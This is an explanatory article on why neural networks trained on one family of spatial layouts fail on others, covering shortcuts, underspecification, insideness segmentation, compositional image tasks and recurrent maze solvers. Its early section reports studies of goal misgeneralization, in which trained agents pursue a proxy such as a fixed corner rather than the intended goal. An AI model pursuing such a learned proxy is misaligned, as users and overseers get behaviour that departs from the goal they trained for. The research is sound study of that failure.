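# Failure of neural networks on spatial layouts unlike those they were trained on

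## Spatial tasks, training layouts and what a perfect score shows

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the program's outputs match the right answers in a collection of examples. In a spatial task, the right answer depends on where things are. Such tasks include finding the way out of a maze, identifying which points in a picture lie inside a closed curve, and deciding where a robot arm should reach for a cup. Researchers usually write a program that generates many examples, or record a fixed set of scenes. A network can answer every new example from that source correctly and still fail when the walls, objects or points are arranged differently.

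A *layout* is the arrangement of walls, objects, pieces or points in one example of a spatial task. The *generator* is whatever produces the layouts, such as a maze-making algorithm or a set of demonstration scenes. The *training distribution* is the range of layouts the generator produces for training and how often each kind appears.

### A board with the flag in one corner

In an invented task, a neural network moves a piece one cell at a time on a ten-by-ten board divided into 25 two-by-two blocks. Some cells hold walls, one holds a flag, and the piece starts near the middle. The network receives the whole board as input and succeeds if the piece ends in the same block as the flag. The program that generates the boards places the walls at random, always leaving a path to the flag, so it almost never makes the same board twice. But it always puts the flag somewhere in the top-left block.

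A network trained on these boards could learn the rule "go to the flag" or the rule "go to the top-left block". Following either rule takes skill, since the piece has to get round the walls. Both rules take the piece to the same block on every board from this generator, so both score 100 per cent. If the flag is instead equally likely to be in any cell, "go to the flag" still scores 100 per cent, but "go to the top-left block" succeeds only when the flag is there, about 4 per cent of the time. Reflecting the original boards left to right moves the flag to the top right without making the routes harder, and "go to the top-left block" then fails on every board.

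*In-distribution accuracy* is the share of new examples from the training distribution that a network gets right. An *out-of-distribution test* uses layouts that the training generator never or almost never produces. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes any difference between the training and test distributions. It uses the term *covariate shift* only when the inputs change but the relation between input and right answer stays the same. Moving the flag is a covariate shift because the task is still to reach the flag, and the move would make little difference to a person who understood the task.

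Real experiments have produced cases much like this example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) reports that the robot controller π0 associates the names of objects with their locations in training.

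### What the average leaves out

Write P(x) for the probability that the generator produces layout x, f(x) for the network's answer (on the board above, the block where the piece stops) and g(x) for the right answer. The accuracy of f on P is then

A(f, P) = Σ P(x) · c(x)

where the sum runs over all possible layouts, and c(x) is 1 if f(x) = g(x) and 0 otherwise. Each layout counts in proportion to its probability. A layout with P(x) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, whatever the network does with it. So if f and g agree wherever P(x) is above zero, A(f, P) equals 1, and f may be wrong on every other layout there is. For another distribution Q, made up entirely of layouts that P never produces, A(f, Q) can take any value from 0 to 1. The perfect score on P puts no limit on it.

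Researchers normally check a network on a held-out test set of examples kept out of training. A high score rules out mere memorisation, because a network that had only memorised its training boards would fail on new ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result of such a check as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same distribution. That guarantee is enough for someone who will only use the network on boards from the same generator. But the check cannot separate the two rules, because every held-out board also has its flag in the top-left block, where the rules agree. A larger test set would not help, because it would only add more boards of this kind.

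A few exceptions in the data make little difference. Suppose the generator puts the flag outside the top-left block on one board in a thousand. The rule "go to the top-left block" then scores 99.9 per cent, which most people would read as success with a little noise. A random test set of 1,000 boards has a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) of containing no exceptions.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training runs into the same difficulty. Its main illustration is a simulated mouse in a maze, where the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. A maze is *non-distinguishing* if every best way of getting to the corner is also a best way of getting to the cheese, and *distinguishing* if some best way of getting to the corner loses the mouse at least a set amount of reward, C. Distinguishing mazes make up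 a share α of training and a larger share β of what comes afterwards. Suppose training stops at a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training could return a policy that seeks the corner perfectly after training and falls short of the best achievable score on the cheese by more than β times C. The theorem shows that this can happen but not how often, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left out of the proof any preference a network might have for one rule over another.

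A better learning method would not solve the problem by itself. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves this as follows. Suppose two candidate rules agree on an infinite set of inputs, and all training examples come from that set. The examples look the same whichever rule is true, so a learning method has no basis for answering differently in the two cases. Wherever the rules disagree, its answer is wrong for at least one of them. When test inputs come from the whole space, the learner will therefore have a substantial error at least half of the time for at least one of the two rules, however many training examples it has seen. More examples do help when they can fall anywhere and the list of candidate rules is finite. The chance of picking a wrong rule then shrinks in proportion to (1 − d)ⁿ after n examples, where d is the smallest share of training examples on which any two candidates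 differ. On the flag boards d is zero, so the chance does not shrink.

Predicting the right answer beyond the training data requires an assumption about how it continues there. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) gives an example with numerical inputs. If the true function is known to continue in a straight line outside the observed range, its values inside the range determine its values outside. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) likewise calls the problem ill-posed without assumptions that connect the training data to the new case. Assuming a straight line is not much use for mazes. A neural network's assumptions are built into its design and training procedure, and usually nobody has written them down.

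### Shortcuts and underspecification

A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution because of a regularity there, and wrong answers when that regularity is absent. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) made the term common and applied it to several older observations, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. In the same year, D'Amour and colleagues published their account of underspecification, which starts from the fact that a training procedure can return many different networks with equally good test scores.

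Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network of three fully connected layers (each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but no better than random guessing when position no longer went with shape. Nothing in the training pictures shows that shape is the intended rule, because at least three rules fit them: judge by shape, judge by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

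Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network would have been unable to take this shortcut because it applies the same small filters at every position of an image. Elsewhere in the article, they claim only that convolution makes location harder to use. The weaker claim seems safer to us given the later evidence, because convolutional layers often feed into fully connected ones that can recover information about position. The agents of Abdel Sadek and colleagues have this kind of design, and some still learned to head for the corner.

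Underspecification is easiest to see in a model with only two unknowns. D'Amour and colleagues fitted a standard epidemic model to the early weeks of a simulated outbreak, when infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious period. The early data therefore determine only this difference, not the two values separately. For example, a transmission rate of 0.5 per day with an infectious period of 5 days gives the same early curve as a rate of 0.4 with 10 days. Pairs like these fitted the observed data identically but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The fitting procedure's arbitrary starting value determined which pair it produced.

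D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict built into the data, where the shortcut scores better in training than the intended rule. The flag boards are underspecified because both rules score 100 per cent. If the generator had sometimes hidden the flag from view, "go to the top-left block" would have scored higher than looking for the flag, and training would have pushed every network towards it. The two cases call for different evidence because networks that went through the same training should share the same defect under a built-in conflict, but may differ from one run to the next under underspecification. They may differ even if only the random seed changes (the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the examples).

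*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of a speech recognition model that differ in their seed. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training source, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings. The run that scored best on the first set scored worst on the second. Six runs are few, and speech is not a spatial task, but the result suggests that in experiments with mazes and boards, a single network that passes or fails an out-of-distribution test is weak evidence about what the same training would produce a second time.

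### Larger, differently built, or without structure

"Unlike the training layouts" covers at least three changes, and a network may cope with one of them and not another.

The mildest change is to make the board larger while generating it by the same rules. A larger layout usually takes more steps to solve, but each part of it resembles parts of the training layouts.

A test layout can also match the training layouts in size but have new structure, meaning a feature that the training generator never makes. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) varied both size and structure. The networks were trained on mazes of 9 by 9 cells without loops, in which the starting cell had exactly one open neighbour. One network solved every such test maze up to 99 by 99 cells, but it lost accuracy quickly once small mazes contained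 loops, a failure that testing size alone would have missed.

*Unstructured data* are layouts placed at random or taken from the world, without the regularities of the training generator. They can be hard to obtain, because even a random layout has to come from some procedure, which may introduce a bias of its own. In *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021) needed images of closed curves to test whether networks could label each pixel as inside or outside. More than 10⁴⁷ such curves are possible on a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers knew of no way to generate them without some bias. They instead wrote several generators, each with its own family of shapes, and tested networks across families.

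Random layouts may also have no right answer. Geirhos and colleagues say a good out-of-distribution test must have one. A network trained on photographs can be shown white noise, for example, but no label for the noise would be correct. Closed curves meet this condition because the picture determines which pixels are inside. Random walls, however, can make a maze unsolvable. Some of the test mazes used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues had no solution, so even a flawless agent could not have got a full score.

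Benchmark designers have begun to build in variation. The robot benchmark *GeoMind* (2026) samples many scenes for each task, so a model cannot score well by memorising a set of coordinates. However, the sampling preserves the spatial structure that defines the task, so the benchmark tests models on new positions more than on new structure.

### Scoring a pixel, an image or an attempt

Accuracy figures also depend on what counts as one answer. When the output is a picture, researchers can score each pixel or the whole image, and Villalobos and colleagues did both. Their *per-pixel accuracy* is the average of the share of inside pixels labelled correctly and the share of outside pixels labelled correctly. If nine tenths of a picture lies outside the curve, a network that labels every pixel "outside" scores 90 per cent on a plain count of pixels but only 50 per cent on their measure. *Whole-image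 accuracy* is stricter, because an image counts as correct only if every scored pixel is correct.

The gap between per-pixel accuracy and the percentage of fully correct images can be very large. Their pictures measured 42 by 42 pixels, or 1,764 in all. If a network got each pixel right with a probability of 99.9 per cent, and its errors were independent, it would complete fewer than one image in five without a mistake. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be higher, but a network can still score in the high nineties per pixel and fail on most images. The stricter measure is the natural one for mazes, since a route with a gap in it doesn't connect the start to the finish. Knutson and colleagues gave a maze 1 point if the network drew a valid path of minimal length and 0 otherwise. The drawback of a strict measure is that an output with one stray pixel scores zero,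 the same as one that bears no relation to the task. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, therefore looked at individual wrong pictures as well as the percentage of fully correct ones.

When a network acts, as in controlling a robot, researchers usually score each attempt as a success or a failure. If the task is to put a cup on a shelf, the success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot does so. Game researchers often report the return instead, which is the total reward an agent collects, sometimes with later rewards counting for less.

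### The kinds of network

Convolutional networks suit images because their small filters respond to local patterns such as edges and corners, and further layers combine these patterns over wider areas. A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same block of computation to its own intermediate result. Researchers can run it for more rounds on a larger maze, which makes it a natural candidate for tasks that need many small steps. A transformer splits its input into pieces (patches of an image, cells of a board, words) and uses an operation called attention to relate the pieces to one another, even when they are far apart. Most large language models are transformers. A *policy* is any network that chooses actions from what it observes, and it may be convolutional, recurrent or a transformer. A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction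 and outputs movements.

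## Image networks that learn the look of the training shapes

### Letters in places where the network had not seen them

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, but it can still fail to recognise a letter outside the place where it learned it. Biscione and Bowers (2020), in *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs*, tested this with VGG16, a widely used convolutional network. Their items came from six collections, which included handwritten letters, digits and pictures of clothing. For training, they placed each 50 by 50 pixel item at the middle of the left edge of a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels. They then tested the network with the same items at positions across the canvas. A network that had started from random weights was accurate only where it had seen the items in training.

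Convolution does not justify this expectation, because it is only roughly *equivariant*, which means that when the letter moves, the pattern of filter responses moves with it. Recognising the letter anywhere requires *invariance*, which means that the final answer stays the same. The layers after the filters have to connect the shifted pattern with the old answer, and examples at a single position don't train them to do this. VGG16's answers clearly depended on position, which is further evidence that convolution alone would not have kept a network from using the shortcut with the stars and moons.

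Better training data mostly solved the problem. A copy of VGG16 that had first learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, recognised the items all over the canvas after the same training at the left edge. Biscione and Bowers suspected that this was because ImageNet training shifts the photographs around. They therefore replaced the photographs in the first stage of training with simple items scattered over the whole canvas, and this also worked for most combinations of first-stage and second-stage items. It worked badly when the first stage used very simple items, such as a set of only two images, and the second stage used more complex ones. After the first stage, the network's internal responses to an item and to a shifted copy of it were very similar, whichever collection it had been trained on. This similarity disappeared after further training on complex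 items at one position, so the network had usually acquired the invariance in the first stage and lost it in the second.

### Two exact ways to tell inside from outside

A training set can include a letter at every position on a canvas, but it cannot include every possible shape. In their insideness study, Villalobos and colleagues examined what happens when the shapes change. The input is an N × N black-and-white image of one closed curve made of horizontal and vertical steps. The curve never crosses or touches itself and stays away from the border. The network has to label each pixel that is not on the curve as inside or outside. The image contains no texture or recognisable objects that the network could use. A small patch around a pixel is not enough either, because the correct label depends on how the curve runs elsewhere. Detecting mirror symmetry also requires a network to relate pixels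 that are far apart.

Two classical methods solve the task exactly. One draws a straight line from the pixel to the edge of the image and counts how often the line crosses the curve. The pixel is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. However, the line may run along the curve for a stretch and then leave it on the side it came from, which should not count as a crossing. To handle this, Villalobos and colleagues use a horizontal line and count the places where a pixel on the line and the pixel directly below it both belong to the curve. A curve that passes from one side of the line to the other adds one to this count, even if it first runs along the line. A curve that touches the line from above adds zero, and one that touches it from below adds two. The count is therefore odd exactly when the number of true crossings is odd.

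A feed-forward network, which passes its input through each layer once, can carry out this method:

1. The first layer adds the values of each pixel and the pixel below it (1 on the curve, 0 elsewhere), subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0. The result is 1 only where both pixels lie on the curve.
2. The next layers add up these results along the line. They use *dilated convolutions*, whose filters read pixels with gaps between them. Doubling the gap at each layer covers the whole line in about log₂(N) layers, or six for an image 42 pixels wide.
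3. The last two layers work out whether the sum is even, using about 3N/2 units at each pixel. For every even number 2k, three units start to respond at 2k − ½, 2k and 2k + ½, and the output layer gives them weights of 2, −4 and 2. Their weighted total is 1 if the sum equals 2k and 0 for every other whole number.

The other method is *colouring*, which spreads the outside inward from the border. At the start, only the border pixels carry the label "outside". In each round the label spreads to neighbouring pixels, except those on the curve. When it can spread no further, whatever is left within the curve is inside. This takes fewer than N² rounds. A recurrent network suits the method because it repeats one local operation, and a single unit per pixel is enough. Let h be close to 1 for a pixel already labelled outside and close to 0 otherwise, and let x be 1 if the pixel is on the curve and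 0 if not. The new value of h is then

h_new = σ( q · ( Σ h − 5x − ½ ) )

where the sum runs over the pixel and its four neighbours, q is a large number, and σ turns a large positive input into nearly 1 and a large negative input into nearly 0. Away from the curve, a single outside neighbour makes the bracket positive, so the pixel becomes outside. On the curve, the term 5x outweighs even five outside pixels, so the spread stops there. The formula is the same for every pixel and every image size.

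Villalobos and colleagues also proved that a convolutional LSTM, a more common recurrent network that keeps a memory at each pixel, can do the colouring with a single filter of 3 by 3 pixels. With weights set by hand, their networks labelled every curve in the study correctly. A network of practical size can therefore solve the task completely, and the experiments test whether training on examples leads to such a solution.

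### Three families of curves

Each of the three generators produces curves with a characteristic look. *Polar* curves are outlines around a centre point, made by placing corners at random angles and distances from it and joining them with straight lines. The researchers made five versions, with at most 4, 9, 14, 19 or 24 corners. *Spiral* curves enclose a winding corridor that grows segment by segment until it runs out of room. *Digs* curves start as a rectangle, and the generator then cuts one to ten trenches of random width and depth into it.

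Each family had 95,000 training images, 5,000 for choosing among the trained networks and 10,000 for testing. The images were 42 by 42 pixels, although an appendix gives 32 by 32 for Polar. Villalobos and colleagues kept a test curve only if, compared with any training curve, at least a quarter of its pixels lay in different places, so near-copies could not inflate the scores. The networks also could not have memorised every answer, because by the researchers' lower bound there are more than 10⁶¹ possible curves even at 35 by 35 pixels.

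They trained several thousand networks per family with different settings and reported the ones that did best on the 5,000 selection images. Three designs labelled every pixel correctly in close to 100 per cent of new Polar images: a network with dilated convolutions, a stack of two convolutional LSTMs, and U-Net, a design widely used for medical images. A single convolutional LSTM and a network with filters as long as the whole line in the crossing method did much worse, even on their own training images. These two designs are the closest to those in the proofs. Weights that solve the task exist for both, but training did not produce them.

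The successful networks then had to label curves from sources they had not been trained on. Networks trained on Polar curves with few corners failed on those with more corners, while networks trained with up to 24 corners did well on all five Polar versions. The 24-corner networks failed on Spiral and Digs curves, however, so a researcher who tested only Polar curves might have wrongly concluded that they had learned the task. Networks trained on Spiral curves likewise failed on Polar and Digs curves.

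Training on photographs removed the problem for the letters but not for the curves. The researchers took DeepLabv3+, a strong network for dividing photographs into regions that had already been trained on photographs, and retrained its last layer on Polar and Spiral curves together. It got 36.58 per cent of whole images right on those two families and 2.18 per cent on Digs. Trained from random weights, it never got a whole image right. This is a weaker test than the others because the network did not master even the families it was trained on, where most of its wrong pixels lay close to the curve.

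### What the networks responded to

Villalobos and colleagues examined what the network with dilated convolutions had learned by finding the nine test images that most strongly activated each of several units. One unit in the second layer responded most to closely spaced parallel lines, and one in the sixth layer responded to the empty space at the centre of a spiral. Neither feature is enough to determine whether a pixel is inside a curve in general, but both could help on curves from the Spiral generator. Nine images per unit are weak evidence of what a whole network computes, but they are consistent with the stronger evidence from the network's failure on new families of curves.

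The researchers could watch the recurrent network's labels spread from round to round. The two-layer LSTM trained on Polar and Spiral curves correctly spread the label inward from the border, but it also spread the label from the curve itself in both directions. A correct method cannot do this, because a pixel next to the curve contains no local sign of which side is the outside. The network had learned to spread labels but not to stop at the curve, and it must have used some other regularity of the two families to reach the right labels.

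Adding a second family to the training set did not reliably help, though it might be expected to, since features of spirals are no use on Polar curves. U-Net, and a version of the two-layer LSTM that did not start with the border marked as outside, did better on Digs after training on Polar alone than after training on both families. The network with dilated convolutions scored more than six percentage points lower on the Polar and Spiral test images when trained on both, although it still fitted the training images almost perfectly. Penalising large weights, a standard way to reduce such overfitting, did not help.

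A likely explanation is that a network can fit two families of curves by learning the cues of each, without learning a rule that covers both, and a third family may have neither set of cues. The contrast with the letters fits this explanation, because scattering items over the canvas covered every position in the test, whereas two families cover very little of the space of possible curves.

### Training on smaller images

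The fix that worked for recurrent networks was training them on smaller images. Villalobos and colleagues wrote a fourth generator that draws a curve by random walk, choosing each permitted direction with equal probability and backing out of dead ends until it returns to its starting point. They generated these curves at seven image sizes, from 8 by 8 to 42 by 42 pixels, and trained two recurrent networks on each size. They then tested the networks on the original Polar, Spiral and Digs images, running them for 60 rounds.

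When trained on images of the best size, both networks labelled every pixel correctly in at least 80 per cent of the images in each family, although they had seen none of the three families in training. The best size was 18 by 18 pixels for the two-layer LSTM and 14 by 14 for a simpler recurrent network. The new generator alone does not explain the improvement, because the two-layer LSTM got fewer than 40 per cent of the Spiral and Digs images right when it learned from random-walk curves at the full 42 by 42 pixels.

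Training on small images helps a recurrent network because a curve in a small image needs few rounds. In the main experiments the network gets feedback only on the labels after the last round, so training has to trace each error back through every earlier round to work out how to change the weights. This signal becomes unreliable over many rounds. The smallest size was not the best, because very small images contain too few different curves to learn from. In a separate test with the image size fixed, both networks did well on the new families after training with few rounds and failed after training with many. The simpler network failed at fewer rounds than the LSTM.

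Once a network has learned the right local operation, image size matters much less, because a larger or more winding curve only requires more rounds. In the network trained on small images, the labels spread from the border round by round and stopped at the curve, as in the colouring method. Its internal values differed from those in the hand-built solution, so such a network can implement the method in more than one way.

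In another experiment, the researchers trained the simpler recurrent network on the correct result of a single colouring round, which removed the long chain of rounds. Only 64 combinations of relevant inputs are possible, because the curve either passes through the pixel or not, and the pixel and each of its four neighbours are either labelled outside or not. About 40 per cent of the random starting weights led to a perfect fit. After fewer than 1,000 examples, the network could repeat its one-round operation and label more than 99 per cent of the images in every family correctly. But this approach requires someone to know the algorithm already, which defeats much of the purpose of learning from examples. The LSTMs could not fit even the single round.

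Networks trained with the small-image method still make at least one error on up to a fifth of the images in some families, and the method applies only to recurrent networks. Villalobos and colleagues found no comparable way to get a feed-forward network to learn the crossing method and left the question open.

### Newer models on related tasks

No one appears to have published a test of more recent segmentation networks on these three families. The closest recent evidence comes from large vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text.

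*CurveBench* (Mohseni, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) tests such models on hand-drawn pictures of several closed curves, some inside others. The model has to write out which region lies directly within which, and only a completely correct answer counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, answered correctly in 71.1 per cent of attempts on simple pictures and 28.7 per cent on a harder set with polygons, map-like contours, mazes and crowded pictures.

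In an experiment closer to the one with the three families, Mohseni and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on only the simple pictures. Its accuracy rose from 21.7 to 31.7 per cent on new simple pictures, but only from 7.9 to 9.0 per cent on the harder set, a difference of five pictures out of 456. A second version, trained with a slightly different reward, scored below the starting model on the harder set. The two sets differ in difficulty as well as style, so the result does not show that the model had merely learned the look of the simple pictures.

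One task in *MindTopo*, a benchmark by Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), comes closer to testing insideness. The picture shows a fenced enclosure from above, and the model has to name the animals inside the fence. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored highest, with 42.33 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra, which led the benchmark overall, scored 35.33 per cent. Random answers would score about 5.5 per cent. Ge and colleagues also trained a small model on the easier pictures of the task, which raised its accuracy from 9.4 to 58.2 per cent. They attribute the gain to visual patterns that recur across the pictures, such as the layer of fence around a sheep. When they instead trained the model by reinforcement learning on four other spatial tasks, it scored 8.9 per cent on the animal task, slightly less than before training. Reinforcement learning on the animal task gave 25.3 per cent.

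Both benchmarks show that telling inside from outside is still hard for some very capable models. Neither requires a label at every pixel, and a model of this kind can answer wrongly because it misreads the picture or because it writes the answer in the wrong form. We cannot tell from these results whether a current segmentation network trained on Polar and Spiral curves would do better on Digs than the networks of 2021.

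### A perfect score on unfamiliar combinations

The 24-corner networks passed one test on unfamiliar curves but failed the next. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis built an experiment that let them study such a case in detail. Their images resemble the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which small coloured grids change according to a rule. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and shows one red or blue object on a black rectangle. The network receives an image and a digit, 0 or 1, that specifies which of two actions to perform, and it must produce the resulting image. In the Translate task, the two actions move the object in different directions. In the Rotate task, they turn it by 90 or 180 degrees.

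The object's shape, its colour and the action each have two possible values, which makes eight combinations. Training includes only four. Suppose the first is a red square that moves up. The other three change one thing each, so training also includes a blue square moving up, a red object of the second shape moving up, and a red square moving left. One test changes two things at once, as when a blue square has to move left. The hardest test changes all three, so a blue object of the second shape has to move left. Every colour, shape and action appears in training, but not in the combinations tested. The object's size and position vary freely throughout.

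Dimitriadis and Samothrakis trained three standard designs with roughly 4.5 to 6 million weights each, and two that they built for the purpose. Both of these end in a *pointer* layer, which fills each output pixel by selecting an input pixel to copy. One selects the row and column independently. The other selects the column first and then a position within it, which makes it more likely to copy whole rows and columns together. The percentages of completely correct images in the Translate task were approximately as follows.

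| Network | Combinations seen in training | Two things changed | All three changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100 | 10 or less | 0 |
| Convolutional | 100 | 10 or less | 0 |
| Transformer | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Pointer network, column first | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The other pointer network levelled off at about 80 per cent and did slightly worse on the hardest test than on the easier one. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis gave it fewer units in its final layers to keep the total number of weights equal, so its lower score may partly reflect those smaller layers.

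The standard networks' mistakes help explain their scores. When two things were changed, the convolutional network nearly always drew the right object but moved it the wrong way. It used the movement that had gone with that kind of object in training, so in the example above the blue square would go up instead of left. It had tied the action to the object's appearance and did not follow the digit when the two conflicted. The transformer usually performed the right action, but a few pixels of the object were missing or extra, and on the hardest test some had the wrong colour. The fully connected network produced images that hardly resembled the right answer.

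The column-first network moved the image in strips of rows and columns, rather than grouping the object's pixels and moving them together. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis found this by colouring each output pixel by where it came from, which they could do because the network's last layer only copies pixels. Strips are enough for Translate, since moving everything on a row or column also moves the object. The network could therefore score perfectly without learning to handle the object and the action separately, although perfect scores would normally count as good evidence that it had.

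Unlike translation, a quarter turn changes rows into columns, and no network passed the hardest test on the Rotate task. Both pointer networks solved part of the test with two changes, and the column-first one sometimes turned an object correctly by shuffling many strips. The success on Translate had come from the built-in preference for strips, which did not give the networks a general way of moving objects.

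Whether strips are the "wrong" features depends on what the network is for. They are a good method if it only needs to slide objects across a grid. The colouring shows only the last layer, so earlier layers might represent the object in a way it does not reveal. The failure on Rotate does not depend on how one reads the pictures, though, and the researchers would have missed it if they had stopped at Translate.

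Dimitriadis and Samothrakis compared only five designs and did little tuning of their settings. Researchers usually choose the settings that score best on held-out examples from the training distribution, but the standard networks all scored 100 per cent on those, so the scores could hardly have guided the choice.

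## Mazes: a method that works only on the training layouts

Mazes, like closed curves, seem to suit recurrent networks because a harder picture only needs more rounds. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on small mazes and ran them for longer on bigger ones. The networks generalized modestly, from mazes of 9×9 squares to 13×13.

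Two networks from 2022 went much further. Knutson and colleagues tested both in their maze study, which first appeared in 2024 and was presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026. To find out whether the networks had learned a correct method for solving mazes, the researchers changed the size of the test mazes and two other features.

### Two networks that can run for longer

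Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, introduced the recurrent network that Knutson and colleagues call DT-Net. It takes a picture of a maze and returns a picture of the route. A first layer p turns the maze x into a grid of internal values, a block r of convolutional layers revises these values, and a few final layers h turn them into the answer. After m rounds the output is

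h( r^m( p(x) ) )

where r^m means m applications of the same block. Nothing in the formula fixes m, so a network that trained with 30 rounds can run for 3,000.

Earlier networks of this type got worse when they ran for many more rounds than in training, a problem that Bansal and colleagues call overthinking. They made two changes to prevent it. First, the block receives the original maze again in every round, so information about the maze cannot be lost along the way. Second, during training they run the network for a random number of rounds, treat the result as a new starting point, and train the network to reach the solution from there within a random number of further rounds. Training therefore does not reward behaviour that works only in a particular round, such as the fifth.

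On mazes of 59×59 squares, networks with both changes solved 97 per cent on average. Networks whose only change was receiving the maze again in every round solved 83 per cent, and every version without that change failed. A network with both changes also solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201×201 squares, and only one pixel was wrong in 20 of the 26 failures.

PI-Net comes from work by Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. It is an *equilibrium model*, which means that its answer comes from a state z* that another round would leave unchanged:

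z* = f(x, z*)

Such a state is a *fixed point*, and a numerical solver searches for it. "PI" stands for *path independence*, which means that a repeated calculation ends up in the same place wherever it begins. Repeatedly replacing a number z with (z + 1)/2 leads to 1 from any starting value, whereas the result of repeatedly adding 1 depends on the starting value and the number of steps. Anil and colleagues found that networks with this property made better use of extra rounds. In one comparison on 13×13 mazes, a path-independent network solved every maze, even from internal starting values that the researchers had picked to mislead it. The same attack reduced the share of mazes that a path-dependent network solved from 87 per cent to zero.

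DT-Net and PI-Net have about 780,000 weights each, so a difference in size cannot explain a difference in their results.

### The training mazes

Both networks learned from the same 50,000 mazes, each 9×9 squares. These dimensions include squares for the walls, so a 9×9 maze has 5×5 rooms and a 99×99 maze has 50×50.

The generator uses randomised depth-first search. It begins with a wall between every two neighbouring rooms. Starting from one room, it repeatedly moves to a random unvisited neighbour and removes the wall between the two rooms. When the current room has no unvisited neighbours, it backtracks until it reaches a room that has one, and it stops when it has visited every room. Because it never removes a wall to enter a room it has already visited, the maze has no loops, and exactly one route connects any two rooms. The generator also always puts the start in a dead end, a room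 with a single opening.

These regularities remove part of the problem of finding the shortest route. A maze without loops has only one route from start to goal, so the network never has to compare routes in training. It also never has to choose between several ways out of the start.

### Larger mazes

Knutson and colleagues first changed only the size. They generated 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9×9 to 99×99, all without loops and with the start in a dead end. With 3,000 rounds, DT-Net solved all of them. Bansal and colleagues had reported a lower average of 97 per cent at 59×59, but Knutson and colleagues had chosen the best of the published networks. PI-Net was nearly perfect up to 59×59 but less accurate on larger mazes. Its scores were the same after 1,000 rounds as after 3,000, so more rounds would probably not have helped.

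PI-Net's result also depended on a solver setting that limits how many earlier states the solver can store. With a limit of 40, which appears to have been the original value, the network failed on every 49×49 maze. Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000 before running their tests. A researcher who kept the old limit might have concluded that the network could not handle larger mazes, although its weights were the same.

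Bansal and colleagues explained their networks' success on large mazes by saying that the networks seem to converge to a fixed point. Anil and colleagues had already seen networks give correct answers while their internal values kept cycling, and Knutson and colleagues found that this is normal for DT-Net. After 3,000 rounds, DT-Net was alternating between two internal states on 79 of 100 mazes at 9×9 and on 98 of 100 at 59×59, while its answers stayed correct. PI-Net reached a fixed point on every maze they checked, including the 69×69 mazes, some of which it got wrong. Convergence was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. A program that runs DT-Net until its internal values stop changing might never finish.

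### A start with more than one way out

For the second change, Knutson and colleagues kept the mazes free of loops but let the start be any room except the end and the rooms next to it. On 9×9 mazes, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.72 and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94.

These figures understate the effect because a randomly chosen starting room is sometimes a dead end, and those mazes match the training distribution. If a fifth of the starts were dead ends, for example, and DT-Net solved all of those mazes, its accuracy on the rest would be 65 per cent. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of openings at the start increased.

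Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the failures. Some answers were wrong by one or two pixels, and others lacked large parts of the route. But they noted that the mistakes were often in the start square or right next to it, and that the share of failures stayed roughly constant as the mazes grew. Both observations would make sense if the networks had learned to mark any opening beside the start as part of the route. This would have worked in training, where the one room next to the start was always on the route, but it would cause errors when the start had two openings. The problem would not get worse with size, since a large maze also has only one start. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it does not account for the answers with large parts missing.

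### Filling dead ends by hand

The third change was to add loops. DT-Net's failure on them is easiest to understand through *dead-end filling*, a simple method for solving mazes on paper. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues describe one round of the method, which discards every position that has only one neighbour left, except the start and the goal. The rounds repeat until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are the answer.

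Here is a maze of 3×3 rooms, with the start at A and the end at I:

```
+---+---+---+
| A   B   C |
+---+   +---+
| D   E   F |
+   +---+   +
| G   H | I |
+---+---+---+
```

1. C opens only to B, and H only to G. Both are dead ends, so fill them in.
2. G now has only one open neighbour, D. Fill in G.
3. D now has only E. Fill in D.
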